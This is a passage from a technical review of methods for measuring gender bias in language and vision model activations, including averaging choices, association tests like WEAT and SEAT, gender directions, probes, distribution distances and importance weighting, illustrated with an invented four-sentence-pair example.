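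The first token can also distort an average. Many models insert a marker at the start of every text, and its hidden state can be very large. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report that the norm of this vector peaks at 310 times the usual size in Llama-3.1-8B. The marker is identical in both versions of a minimal pair, so subtracting one from the other removes it, but it does not cancel when the groups' texts differ in length. If the marker's value is 3,000 in some unit where other tokens are near zero, the average is 300 in a ten-token text and 150 in a twenty-token text. If a collection's sentences about women were longer, that unit would show a large gap that has nothing to do with gender. Gahtan and colleagues tried leaving out the first token and rescaling every token's vector to the same norm before averaging. Both are easy to do, and either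 can change the results considerably.

### Four pairs and three units

Suppose a researcher records the activations of three units at the last token in one middle layer, using four minimal pairs of sentences like "My friend is a nurse and she works nights". The activations in this example are invented.

| Pair | A, "he" | A, "she" | B, "he" | B, "she" | C, "he" | C, "she" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
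| Nurse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Electrician | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 26 | 23 |
| Teacher | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 22 | 23 |
| Programmer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 24 | 25 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | 23 | 24 |

Unit A is always 1 higher for "she", so it seems to encode the pronoun. Unit B is 5 when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the occupation and 3 when it does not. Unit C has much larger values than the other two and no obvious pattern.

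### Rescaling

Unit C's activation is large enough to strongly affect any average, but size is a poor guide to importance. Each layer rescales the hidden state before using it, so the vector's direction matters far more than its length. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, a single unit can grow very large without much effect on what the next layer computes.

A researcher can imitate this by dividing each hidden state by its length. For the nurse pair, the "he" vector (1, 3, 20) has length 20.2 and the "she" vector (2, 5, 25) has length 25.6, so they become (0.049, 0.148, 0.988) and (0.078, 0.196, 0.978). The gap in unit C goes from the largest of the three, at +5, to the smallest, at −0.010, and changes sign. This is because A and B increase by a larger proportion than C from "he" to "she".

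With thousands of units, one unit rarely dominates to this extent, though units with very large activations can. Dividing by length also removes differences in overall strength. If every unit's activation were twice as large for one gender, the rescaled vectors would be identical and the score would be zero. Another option is to divide each unit's gap by that unit's usual spread, which gives a standardised gap and doesn't affect the other units.

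### The order of averaging

There are two obvious ways to turn the table into one score. The researcher can average the four "she" values and the four "he" values and then take the absolute gap between the averages:

|average("she") − average("he")|

Or the researcher can take the absolute gap within each pair and average those:

average(|"she" − "he"|)

| "She" minus "he" | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Average over units |
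| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse | +1 | +2 | +5 | +2.67 |
| Electrician | +1 | −2 | −3 | −1.33 |
| Teacher | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1.33 |
| Programmer | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Average first, then compare | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Compare each pair, then average | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.83 |

The second score is nearly three times the first. It can never be smaller, and the two are equal only when a unit's gaps all have the same sign, as in unit A.

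Unit B is the strongest argument for comparing within pairs. It is the only unit that clearly responds to stereotypes, but averaging first gives it a score of 0, while unit A, which responds only to the pronoun, gets a score of 1. *NEAT* (2025), a method for finding the neurons behind a concept, averages male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped sentences before comparing neurons, so it would probably miss a neuron whose response reversed from one occupation to another.

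Unit C is a reason not to average absolute values. Its gaps of +5, −3, +1 and +1 could be a small steady difference plus noise. The noise here is variation due to wording, since a network gives the same activations every time it processes the same sentence. Replacing "works nights" with "works late" might turn the +5 into +1. Positive and negative noise cancel in an ordinary average, but not in an average of absolute values, which are never negative.

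Suppose a unit has no real gender difference and its gaps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3. The average absolute gap will be about 2.4 however many pairs the researcher collects. If the researcher instead averages the signed gaps before taking the absolute value, the expected result with 400 pairs is only about 0.12. A score built from absolute gaps therefore means little until the researcher knows what value chance alone would produce.

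As a compromise, the researcher can write many sentences for each occupation, average the signed gaps within each occupation, and then take the absolute values of those averages. This mostly cancels noise from the wording but keeps a pattern like unit B's. The researcher can also subtract the average gap for electrician and programmer from the average gap for nurse and teacher. The result is 0 for unit A, as it should be for a unit that only tracks the pronoun, and 4 for unit B. It is also 4 for unit C, but the whole difference comes from nurse and electrician, because teacher and programmer have the same gap. Four sentences are too few to tell whether unit C responds to stereotypes.

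Fuentes and Mueller found no significant gender difference overall, but they warn that averaging over 20 occupations can mask disparities within particular ones. When they plot the occupations separately, they report significant differences between demographic groups. However, with 20 occupations, several attributes and three models, some comparisons would look significant by chance.

### Averaging over units

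Signed gaps can also cancel out across units. In the programmer pair, the gaps are +1, −2 and +1, which average to zero even though the pronoun changed the activations of all three units.

This cancellation is likely in real networks, because whether a unit goes up or down for "female" is arbitrary. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* lists one neuron in layer 11 that promotes words like "herself" and "woman", and another in layer 14 that promotes "himself" and "male". If a sentence about a nurse raises the first and lowers the second, both changes push the model towards "she", but their average may be close to zero. Absolute or squared gaps prevent the cancellation, but they add up noise again. A gender direction partly avoids both problems, because it gives each unit its own sign and weight.

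Even without cancellation, an average over thousands of units can hide a strong response in a few of them. A gap of 10 in one unit out of 4,096 adds about 0.002 to the average. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared attention activations for correct and incorrect pairings of pronouns with occupations. The differences were several orders of magnitude larger in layers 0 and 8 than in the other layers, but the overall mean was only about 0.00004.

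### Comparing activation levels between groups

An early method avoided this dilution by using only the most active part of a layer. In *InsideBias*, Serna, Peña and colleagues (2020) studied networks that classify faces as male or female. These networks consist of filters, small pattern detectors that scan the whole image. Serna and colleagues averaged each filter's activations over all positions in the image, then took the highest of these averages as the layer's activation level. They also tried averaging over filters, but the maximum worked better. The score was the lowest activation level among the groups divided by the highest, so 1 means no difference.

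Serna and colleagues compared three broad ethnic groups rather than men and women. They trained six networks on faces of which 90% came from one ethnic group, and two on balanced sets of faces. With only 15 test images, the ratio in the last convolutional layer was between 0.69 and 0.90 for the six unbalanced networks, and 0.93 and 0.99 for the two balanced ones. All eight networks classified the 15 faces with almost complete confidence, so the difference was not visible in their outputs.

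The margin between 0.90 and 0.93 is small for eight networks and 15 images. Activation levels also did not always match performance. In one network trained mostly on East Asian faces, the group of European origin had the lowest activation, but accuracy on a larger test set was lowest for the group that combined African and South Asian origins.

The calculation works for any two groups, including women and men, but the interpretation carries over less well. In *InsideBias*, a low activation level was a sign that the training data had contained few faces from a group. A gender classifier has to respond differently to women and men, so a difference in level between them would be hard to interpret as unfairness. The method might make more sense in a network trained for another task, such as recognising emotions, with women underrepresented in the training data.

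Applying it to a language model is even harder. In the four-pair example, the ratio would be 23/24, or 0.96, and would depend entirely on unit C. Units in a hidden state can also be negative, so a low value does not mean a weak response. The ratio would also be a perfect 1 if two groups activated completely different units at the same level.

### Maps of group averages

In *Visualizing Bias in Activations of Deep Neural Networks as Topographic Maps* (2023), Krug, Olson and Stober averaged an image recognition network's activations for each group of faces and subtracted the average over all groups. They arranged the filters on a flat map, with filters that behave alike close together, and coloured them red where a group was above the overall average and blue where it was below. The map shows the filters separately instead of reducing them to a single activation level.

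The maps for women and men were almost exact inverses because of the subtraction. In the four-pair example, unit A averages 2 overall, and subtracting this leaves +0.5 for "she" and −0.5 for "he". With two groups of equal size, the two values must be equal and opposite in every unit. The strength of the colours is more informative. In a deep layer, the colours were stronger for women and men than for groups of randomly chosen faces.

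*Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) extended the maps to three networks and 126 groups, one for each combination of seven ethnic categories, nine age bands and two genders. Age made the largest difference. Differences between women and men appeared mostly between the ages of 10 and 59, which Krug and Stober attribute to hairstyles, make-up and facial hair. Comparing all women with all men would have diluted these differences by including babies and people over 70, much as averaging over occupations hid the response of unit B.

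They also trained probes to tell the 126 groups apart. In the central layers, the probes separated the groups well on the training images but were much less accurate on new ones. A probe with tens of thousands of inputs and at most about 115 training images per group can fit details of individual photographs, so accuracy on the training images is weak evidence that these layers encode the groups in a general way.

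To keep the probes manageable, Krug and Stober had to shrink the activations, either by averaging neighbouring positions in the image or by keeping only one in every few positions. In the early layers, averaging gave lower accuracy on the training images than skipping positions did, and they concluded that it removes more information. But in one of the networks, averaging gave slightly higher accuracy on new images in those layers, so part of what it removed was probably noise.

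## Computing the difference between groups

Pooling leaves one vector per input, so the female and male inputs become two groups of vectors. A researcher can compare the groups by subtracting one group's average from the other's, comparing angles, measuring positions along a line, training a classifier, or comparing the whole spread of values. Each method can return zero when another would detect a difference.

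### Difference in means

The raw gap in one unit is the average for the female inputs minus the average for the male inputs. In the four-pair example, units A and C both have a raw gap of 1. But A only takes values from 1 to 3, while C ranges from 20 to 26. The standardised gap, known as Cohen's d, divides by the usual spread within the groups:

d = (mean(female) − mean(male)) / s

For groups of equal size, s is the square root of the average of their two variances. It is 0.58 for unit A and 2 for unit C, so the standardised gaps are 1.73 and 0.50.

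Psychologists call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but those labels come from studies of people. Here the spread depends on how varied the researcher's sentences are, so adding more occupations will often lower d without any change in the network. With minimal pairs, s can instead be the spread of the gaps across pairs. Unit C's d is then 0.31, and unit A's is infinite because its gap is exactly 1 in every pair, which makes s zero. A standardised gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which spread it used.

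To compare whole hidden states, a researcher can subtract one group's average vector from the other's and take the length of the result:

distance = √(gap₁² + gap₂² + …)

For the three units this is √(1 + 0 + 1), or 1.41.

The same subtraction works for positions along a direction, such as the novice-to-expert direction that Fuentes and Mueller used. If e is that direction and h is a hidden state, the dot product h·e multiplies the two vectors unit by unit and adds up the results. The gap is the average of h·e over the female inputs minus its average over the male inputs. This measure comes closer than the others to testing for unequal treatment.

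A difference in means misses effects that don't change the averages. Unit B, for example, responds to stereotypes but has a gap of zero. A unit that is always 0 for male inputs, and −1 or 1 equally often for female inputs, would also have a gap of zero.

### Association tests

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in the study of word vectors described earlier, compares how close two sets of words are to two other sets. Closeness here means cosine similarity:

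cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. To test whether embeddings link men with careers and women with family, the researcher first computes an association for each name:

s(name) = average cos(name, career words) − average cos(name, family words)

The effect size then compares male and female names:

d = (average s of male names − average s of female names) / (standard deviation of s over all names)

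Caliskan and colleagues obtained an effect size of 1.81 with eight names of each gender. The psychological test they adapted, which about 39,000 people took online, gave 0.72. They warn against comparing the two numbers, because the "subjects" in their version are words, not people.

The WEAT effect size d also cannot exceed 2, because the standard deviation covers male and female names together and so grows with the gap between them. Take two male names with associations of 0.10 and 0.12, and two female names with 0 and 0.02. The gap is 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.051 and d is 1.96. If a method for reducing bias made every association ten times smaller, d would still be 1.96. A value of 1.81 therefore shows that the two sets of names hardly overlap, but not that the link with careers is strong.

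Different situations can produce the same d. Male names may be closer to career words and female names to family words, or both may be closer to career words, with male names more so. Reporting each group's average association separately would distinguish these cases without extra computation. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also advises caution because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. But WEAT can also return zero when bias is present. *The SAME Score* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2024) cites earlier theoretical work showing that the effect size can overlook biases in individual words. For example, if half the words in a set lean female and half lean male, their average association can be zero.

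*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended WEAT to sentences with a test called SEAT. SEAT puts each word into plain templates such as "This is Katie." and applies the same formula to one vector per sentence. On the test of names, careers and family, a simple average of word vectors scored 1.74, while BERT scored 0.08 and ELMo, another early contextual model, scored −0.38. The BERT and ELMo scores were not statistically significant.

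That could mean that BERT and ELMo were less biased, but May and colleagues had reasons to doubt the test. A model that links mathematics with men and the arts with women should probably also link science with men when science is compared with the arts. In BERT, the evidence was very strong for the mathematics link (p = 0.00001) but weak for the science link (p = 0.14). GPT, an early OpenAI model, showed the reverse pattern. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity may suit sentence vectors poorly. A few units with very large values can dominate cosine similarity, which would fit the second explanation. They conclude that the test can detect bias but cannot show its absence.

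They also adapted an experiment on how people judge women in male-dominated jobs. They put male and female names into "… is an engineer" and compared how close the resulting sentences were to words for competence. No result for these sentences was significant after correcting for the number of tests. In some models, names in plain templates did show an association between women and incompetence. Like the expertise direction, this test is meant to detect a change that gender should not cause.

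Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced templates with real Reddit comments. For each word in a WEAT test, their method (CEAT) draws a comment containing the word, takes the word's hidden state there and computes an effect size from all the words together. It repeats this 10,000 times and combines the results:

combined effect = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + τ²)

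Here dᵢ is the effect size in draw i, Vᵢ is the variance within that draw and τ² is the variance between draws. The formula comes from meta-analysis, where Vᵢ measures how uncertain each study's result is. Guo and Caliskan instead use the variance of the associations s, which is on a different scale and probably much smaller than τ². The weights would then be nearly equal, so the combined effect would be close to a plain average.

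BERT's results depended heavily on the choice of comments. On the test of names, careers and family, its combined effect was 0.92 with freely sampled comments and 0.41 when all four models received the same comments. On the test of science and the arts, it changed from −0.07 to 0.17. ELMo's score on the career test barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.31.

Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, call it a "type error" to give a contextual model a single bias value, because its hidden states depend on the text it processes. BERT may show different associations when processing newspaper articles than when processing posts from a misogynistic forum. This is a good reason not to treat the combined effect as a fixed property of BERT. The number still makes sense as an average over a stated collection of comments, particularly if the researcher also reports how much the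 effect varied.

### The gender direction

A gender direction is a vector that points from male to female examples, or the other way round. The simplest version subtracts the vector for "he" from the vector for "she". Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, combined several such pairs by taking the first principal component of their differences, which is the line along which the difference vectors vary most. Other researchers subtract the average male vector from the average female one, or train a linear classifier and use its weights. The position of a hidden state h along a direction g is

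position = h·g / |g|

Dividing by the length of h as well gives the cosine. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted gender-neutral words such as "nurse" to be equally far from "he" and "she". If all vectors have length 1, this is the same as requiring the cosine between "nurse" and the direction from "he" to "she" to be zero. Their summary score, direct bias, averages over a set W of words that ought to be neutral:

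direct bias = (1/|W|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The constant c controls how much small leanings add to the score. With c = 1, a word with a cosine of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum, and with c = 2 it adds only 0.01. Taking absolute values stops "nurse" and "programmer" from cancelling each other out, but the score no longer shows which way either word leans.

Schröder and colleagues prefer the difference between the average female and male vectors, because direct bias based on a principal component can miss words that are closer to one gender. Their formula also connects gender directions to WEAT. Scale all vectors to length 1, and let f and m be the averages of the female and male words. The WEAT association of any word w with the female words is then

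s(w) = cos(w, f − m) × |f − m|

WEAT measures a word's position along a gender direction, multiplied by the distance between the female and male words. If a model gives "he" and "she" nearly identical vectors, every word must have a small association, even a word that clearly leans toward one gender. Schröder and colleagues remove the multiplier to compare scores between models.

A sentence's position on this line isn't enough to tell whether it uses "she" or "he". In the four-pair example, subtracting the average "he" vector from the average "she" vector gives the direction (1, 0, 1). The "she" sentence about the nurse has position (2 + 25)/1.41 = 19.1, and the "he" sentence about the electrician has the same position, (1 + 26)/1.41 = 19.1. Unit C varies so much between sentences that it outweighs the consistent difference between "she" and "he" sentences in unit A.

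### What remains after removing the direction

A researcher can remove the gender direction from a word vector by subtracting the part that lies along it:

w′ = w − (w·g)g, with g scaled to length 1

Direct bias is then zero by construction. Gonen and Goldberg (*Lipstick on a Pig*, 2019) examined two methods of debiasing word vectors and found that words still clustered by gender, so gender could be recovered from the distances between supposedly neutral words. To see how this can happen, suppose the first coordinate is gender and the second has to do with caring for people, and "nurse" is (0.4, 0.6), "nanny" is (0.5, 0.7) and "plumber" is (−0.4, −0.5). Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves "nurse" and "nanny" close together and "plumber" far away.

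The remaining cluster may reflect what these jobs involve rather than gender. Nurses and nannies both look after people, and a useful embedding should keep that similarity. We cannot tell from distances alone how much of the cluster is stereotype. Either way, a classifier can use the cluster to guess gender. An embedding can therefore contain gender information even when its direct bias is zero, because direct bias only measures how far words lean along one particular vector.

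### A test with explicit gender cues

A gender direction can also show whether a word's hidden state responds to the rest of the sentence. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books. They collected up to 200 occurrences of each word in male–female pairs such as "koning" (king) and "koningin" (queen), and trained a linear classifier to separate the two genders. They left out "zij" because it means both "she" and "they". The classifier reached about 92% accuracy, and they used its weights as the gender direction.

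Next they put occupations into sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (the woman is a plumber) and recorded which side of zero the occupation's hidden state fell on. The side matched the subject's gender in 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype and 43.7% of those that did not.

Some Dutch occupations have a special female form, such as "directrice" for a female director. For women in male-dominated jobs, the hidden state fell on the female side 83% of the time with a female form and only 9% of the time with the ordinary form. The results for ordinary forms are more striking when rearranged by occupation:

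| Occupation, ordinary form | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Male-dominated | 93% on the male side | 91% on the male side |
| Female-dominated | 60% on the female side | 60% on the female side |

The subject's gender made almost no difference to which side the occupation fell on. That supports the paper's claim that stereotypes outweighed explicit cues, but counting sides ignores how far to that side the occupation fell. If "vrouw" moved "loodgieter" from 3 to 1 on the male side, the count would not change, even though the cue had an effect. Comparing positions within each minimal pair would have revealed such shifts.

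A linear classifier decides by the sign of h·g + b, where b is a constant that it learns. The formula for the score leaves out b, which also shifts the zero point and could put some words on the wrong side. The shift was probably not overwhelming, since most female-dominated occupations still fell on the female side.

The direction may also partly measure word endings, because some of the female words used to build it, such as "koningin", have female endings too. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate endings from stereotypes. The model was also small and learned from about 26 million words of text. The experiment cannot support the subtitle's claim that BERT "ignores" explicit gender cues, because the model may have stored the subject's gender at another word or along another direction.

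### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe predicts gender by multiplying each unit's activation by a weight, adding the results and comparing the total with a threshold. Its accuracy is the share of new inputs it classifies correctly. If 70% of the inputs are male, a probe that always predicts "male" scores 70%, so accuracy should be compared with a baseline.

A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising particular words. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, keeps that label wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Suppose one probe predicts the gender of names with 95% accuracy, and another predicts arbitrary "red" and "blue" labels for the same names with 85% accuracy. The difference, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is only 10 points, so most of the first probe's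 success could come from memorisation. As another precaution, Klein and colleagues tested their classifier on words it had not seen in training.

Their best single-unit probe reached 77%, yet removing that unit left the full classifier above 92%. Many of the single-unit probes recognised nearly all male words but few female ones. They interpret this as a sign that male information is spread more widely, but that does not follow. A probe that recognises 95% of male words and 5% of female words labels 95% of both male and female words as male, so its unit carries no information about gender.

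### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard gender was to extract. A probe that needed 100 examples and one that needed 100,000 can be equally accurate. Description length accounts for this by treating the probe as a way of compressing the gender labels.

Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. With two genders, each label costs one bit if the sender knows nothing. The sender transmits a first block at that price, trains a probe on it, and uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap. The sender then retrains on all the labels sent so far and continues:

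description length = labels in first block − Σ log₂ p(correct label)

compression = number of labels / description length

If 1,000 labels take 250 bits, the compression is 4. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used this method on 396,347 biographies. They print the ratio inverted, but their results make sense only in the form used here, because they interpret higher values as more gender information and report values above 20.

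In BERT and three similar models, compression fell through the early and middle layers, then rose near the end and was highest in the final layer. Shortly before the rise, compression was lower in the trained models than in copies with random parameters, which means training had made gender harder to extract in those layers. The random copies serve as a baseline because random parameters do not erase the input, so a probe can still tell "she" from "he".

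The final-layer compression was 23.47 for BERT-base and 23.08 for BERT-large. These figures do not support Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's suggestion that larger models tend to store more gender information, although BERT-large did store more in its first layers. Training BERT-large on text with altered gender terms roughly halved its final-layer compression, to 11.98, but gender remained very easy to predict from the activations. The code length per label rose only from 0.043 to 0.083 bits, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of 97% before this training and 94% after.

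Biographies normally contain "he" or "she", so these scores probably reflect mostly how well each layer preserves the pronoun. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained the models to predict occupations, compression fell sharply, often below that of the random networks. This training evidently made gender harder to extract, although that was not its aim.

### When every linear probe fails

A theorem connects the difference in means to linear probes. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that a linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than giving every input the same answer if and only if the average female and male vectors differ. Loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and the theorem covers the usual convex kinds, such as cross-entropy.

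The first half follows from the fact that a linear probe only multiplies and adds, so its average output for a group equals its output for that group's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, the probe's average output is therefore the same for both. With a convex loss, the average penalty over several outputs is never lower than the penalty for their average. A probe that always gives the shared average, without using the activations, therefore has an expected loss no higher than the original probe's.

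*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) expresses the same condition as zero covariance between activations and concept. For two genders, the two versions are equivalent because

covariance = q(1 − q) × (average female vector − average male vector)

where q is the share of female inputs.

Unit B meets this condition, since it averages 4 for both pronouns. Its values are also the same in both groups (3 twice and 5 twice), so no probe, linear or not, could detect gender across the four pairs from unit B alone.

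This changes once the probe has more information. Among the nurse sentences alone, unit B is 3 for "he" and 5 for "she", so a probe that knew the occupation could separate them perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar distinction between removing a concept overall and removing it within each category of a task. Unit B can also help when a probe reads all three units. The score

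2 × A − B + C

is 19, 23, 23 and 23 for the "he" sentences and 24, 24, 24 and 28 for the "she" sentences, so a threshold of 23.5 classifies all eight correctly. Without unit B, no linear probe can get more than seven right. Subtracting B cancels some of the variation in C that has nothing to do with gender. A large weight in a probe is therefore not evidence that the unit itself differs between women and men. With three weights and a threshold fitted to eight sentences, the perfect result could also easily be luck.

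Belrose's theorem concerns a probe's loss, so making the two groups' averages equal does not guarantee that the probe's accuracy will fall to chance. Suppose a unit's activation is 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four female inputs and 0 for four male inputs. Both averages are 0, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies seven of the eight inputs correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* raises the same issue for the kind of ranking score that Agarwal used to compare pooling rules. That score is 0.75 in this example, compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

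### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing all the values in each group detects differences even when the averages are equal. For one unit and two groups of equal size, a simple method is to sort each group's values, pair them in order, and average the absolute gaps. The result is the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, sometimes called the earth mover's distance. For unit C, the sorted values are 20, 22, 24 and 26 for "he" and 23, 23, 25 and 25 for "she". The gaps are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so the distance is 1.5. The distance is 1 for unit A and 0 for unit B.

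The earlier unit that was always 0 for men and −1 or 1 for women would have a distance of 1, even though its mean gap is zero. But a researcher can't use the distance to detect unit B's response to stereotypes without comparing the groups within each occupation. The distance also doesn't show which group has the higher values. For whole hidden states with thousands of units, estimating such distances well usually takes many examples.

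Pairwise distances also work for three or more groups. Schröder and colleagues extend the gender direction differently. They choose one group as the default, compute a direction from it to each other group, and remove the overlap between these directions. With women, men and non-binary people, this gives two directions and so two numbers for each word. Every number is relative to the default group, so the choice of default affects how a researcher reads the results.

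*Unequal Representations* (Lepori, 2020) studied gender and race together by comparing whole patterns of distances. Lepori repeatedly sampled ten names common among Black women, ten common among White women and ten words associated with women, then correlated the distances between all 30 vectors with two idealised patterns. One pattern grouped the female words with White women's names, and the other grouped them with Black women's names. In static embeddings, the first pattern had a correlation of 0.67 and the second 0.09. Comparing all women's names with all men's names would have averaged over this difference.

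In a preliminary check on BERT, female words unexpectedly fitted better with Black men's names than with Black women's names. This did not happen with White names. Lepori concluded that BERT represents Black women's names poorly and did not use names in further tests on BERT. Rarity in the training text could explain the poor representation, as it could for the rare names that Wolfe and Caliskan studied.

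### Comparing associations with a reference

DivDist, the framework that Bommasani and Liang propose, also allows any number of groups. Despite its name, which is short for "divergence between distributions", it does not compare clouds of activations. It measures how strongly a concept such as "nurse" is associated with each group, converts these strengths into shares that add up to 1, and compares the shares with a reference:

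bias = Σ |share of group − reference share of group|

One way to obtain the shares from hidden states is to train a probe on sentences that people have labelled by the gender associated with the word. Suppose such a probe links 95% of mentions of nurses with women and 5% with men. The bias is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 relative to equal shares, but 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16 relative to the US workforce, where 87% of nurses are women. The researcher therefore has to state what an unbiased result would be, which most other measures leave implicit. Unlike a position on a gender direction, the shares can also show whether a network exaggerates a real majority. Including non-binary nurses would require a reference share for them too, which labour statistics often lack.

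Errors in the probe distort the result. If the probe mislabels 10% of the mentions of each gender, a true share of 95% women would be measured as 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. The network would then seem to match the workforce closely when it actually exaggerates the share of women.

Bommasani and Liang's other method for hidden states uses cosine similarities as the strengths, so two models with equally large gaps between their cosines could receive quite different scores. For example, cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 give shares of 55% and 45%, and a bias of 0.09 relative to equal shares. If all the vectors had a large component in common, the cosines might instead be 0.90 and 0.85, and the bias would fall to 0.03 even though the gap is still 0.05.

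### Matching measures to questions

The table gives the question that each measure suits best, provided that the inputs suit it too.

| Measure | Question it suits best | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean gap in units | Can gender be read from the activations? | Opposite responses that cancel; differences in spread |
| Mean gap along a direction such as expertise | Does gender change something it should leave alone? | Changes along other directions; opposite responses that cancel |
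| WEAT, SEAT and CEAT | Does the network associate a word with a gender? | The strength of the association; words that cancel |
| Position on a gender direction; direct bias | Does the network associate a word with a gender? | Gender information outside that direction |
| Probe accuracy; description length | Can gender be read from the activations? | Information the probe cannot extract; whether the network uses what it can |
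| Distance between whole distributions | Can gender be read from the activations? | Which group is higher; responses that reverse between occupations |
| DivDist | Does the network associate a word with a gender? | Exaggeration hidden by probe errors; gaps shrunk by high cosines |

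## Weighting units and features by importance

Every score that combines units weights them, even if its formula contains no explicit weights. A plain average gives all units the same weight, while cosine similarity is dominated by units with large activations. In the four-pair example, the average "he" and "she" vectors are (1.5, 4, 23) and (2.5, 4, 24), and their cosine is 0.9992. Unit C supplies 97% of the dot product. Without it, the cosine is 0.980, and the gap from 1 is about 26 times larger.

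### Large activations and easy features

Real models have units like C. In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel reported that one to three units often dominated cosine similarity in models such as BERT and GPT-2, but were not the units that mattered most to the models' behaviour. Standardising each unit, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, largely corrected the problem.

Standardising puts all units on the same scale, but a concept that many units encode still counts for more than one that few encode. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to classify two features of its input. The easy feature could be computed from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network classified both without error on new inputs. Yet in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained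 over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one about 5%. Even the units that encoded the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap.

Unit B's pattern is nonlinear in this sense because whether a pronoun fits the stereotype depends on the combination of pronoun and occupation, which no weighted sum of the two can compute. The pronoun alone is an easy and very common feature, so an unweighted score could consist mostly of ordinary pronoun tracking, even in a network that relies just as much on the stereotype. The tenfold difference comes from artificial inputs and may not hold for language models, although Lampinen and colleagues report similar imbalances in transformers.

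### Weights in the four-pair example

An explicit weight multiplies each unit's gap before the researcher adds the gaps up:

score = w(A) × gap(A) + w(B) × gap(B) + w(C) × gap(C)

The gaps are 1, 0 and 1 if the researcher averages first, and 1, 2 and 2.5 if the researcher compares within pairs first.

| Weights for A, B and C | Average first | Compare each pair first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.67 | 1.83 |
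| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.95 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.25 |

Shifting weight from unit B to unit A more than quadruples one score and lowers the other by about a third. Giving B more weight makes sense when studying stereotypes, and giving A more weight when testing whether the network tracks the pronoun. But averaging before weighting removes B's gap, so a large weight on B then only shrinks the score.

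### How to measure importance

The easiest weights to compute are the absolute values of a probe's coefficients. These depend on the scale of the activations. If all of unit C's activations were ten times larger, a probe would need a coefficient only a tenth as large to get the same effect from the unit. Standardising the activations before training the probe fixes this. A deeper problem is that the coefficients describe how the probe uses a unit, and the network may use it differently or not at all.

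Other methods ask what happens to an output when a unit changes. The researcher first picks a number m to represent the output, such as the log probability of "her" minus that of "his". Activation patching, which Ahsan and colleagues used to locate gender, then swaps a unit's activation a for its value a′ on another input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect for an input x as

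effect = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x)

Ablation instead removes the unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Zero would be a poor choice for unit C, whose activation always stays between 20 and 26, because the network would be running on a value that the unit never produces.

Both methods are slow. Patching every unit of every hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B separately would take 131,072 runs for each pair of sentences, and that is at one token position. Gradient attribution estimates all the effects together from the slope of m, meaning how fast m changes when a unit changes slightly:

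estimated effect = slope of m at a × (a′ − a)

This method takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the same calculation that produces slopes during training. It fails where the slope changes between a and a′. Suppose m stays at 0 until unit B reaches 4, then rises by 1 for each point above 4. In the nurse pair, unit B is 3 for "he" and 5 for "she".

| Method | Result for unit B |
| --- | --- |
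| Patch the "she" value into the "he" sentence | 1 |
| Gradient estimate of the same patch | 0 |
| The same estimate with the slope averaged over ten steps from 3 to 5 | 1 |
| Set to zero in the "he" sentence | 0 |
| Set to zero in the "she" sentence | −1 |

The simple gradient estimate misses the effect because the slope at 3 is zero. Ablation in the "he" sentence also misses it because unit B contributes nothing there. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate in most of the network but too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged slopes over ten steps, a method called integrated gradients.

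*NEAT* applies ablation to gender in GPT-2 large. It feeds the average hidden state of 2,000 biographies from stereotypically male occupations into the model and switches off each neuron in turn. A neuron's male-stereotype score is

Σ |change in log probability of male words| − Σ |change in log probability of female words|

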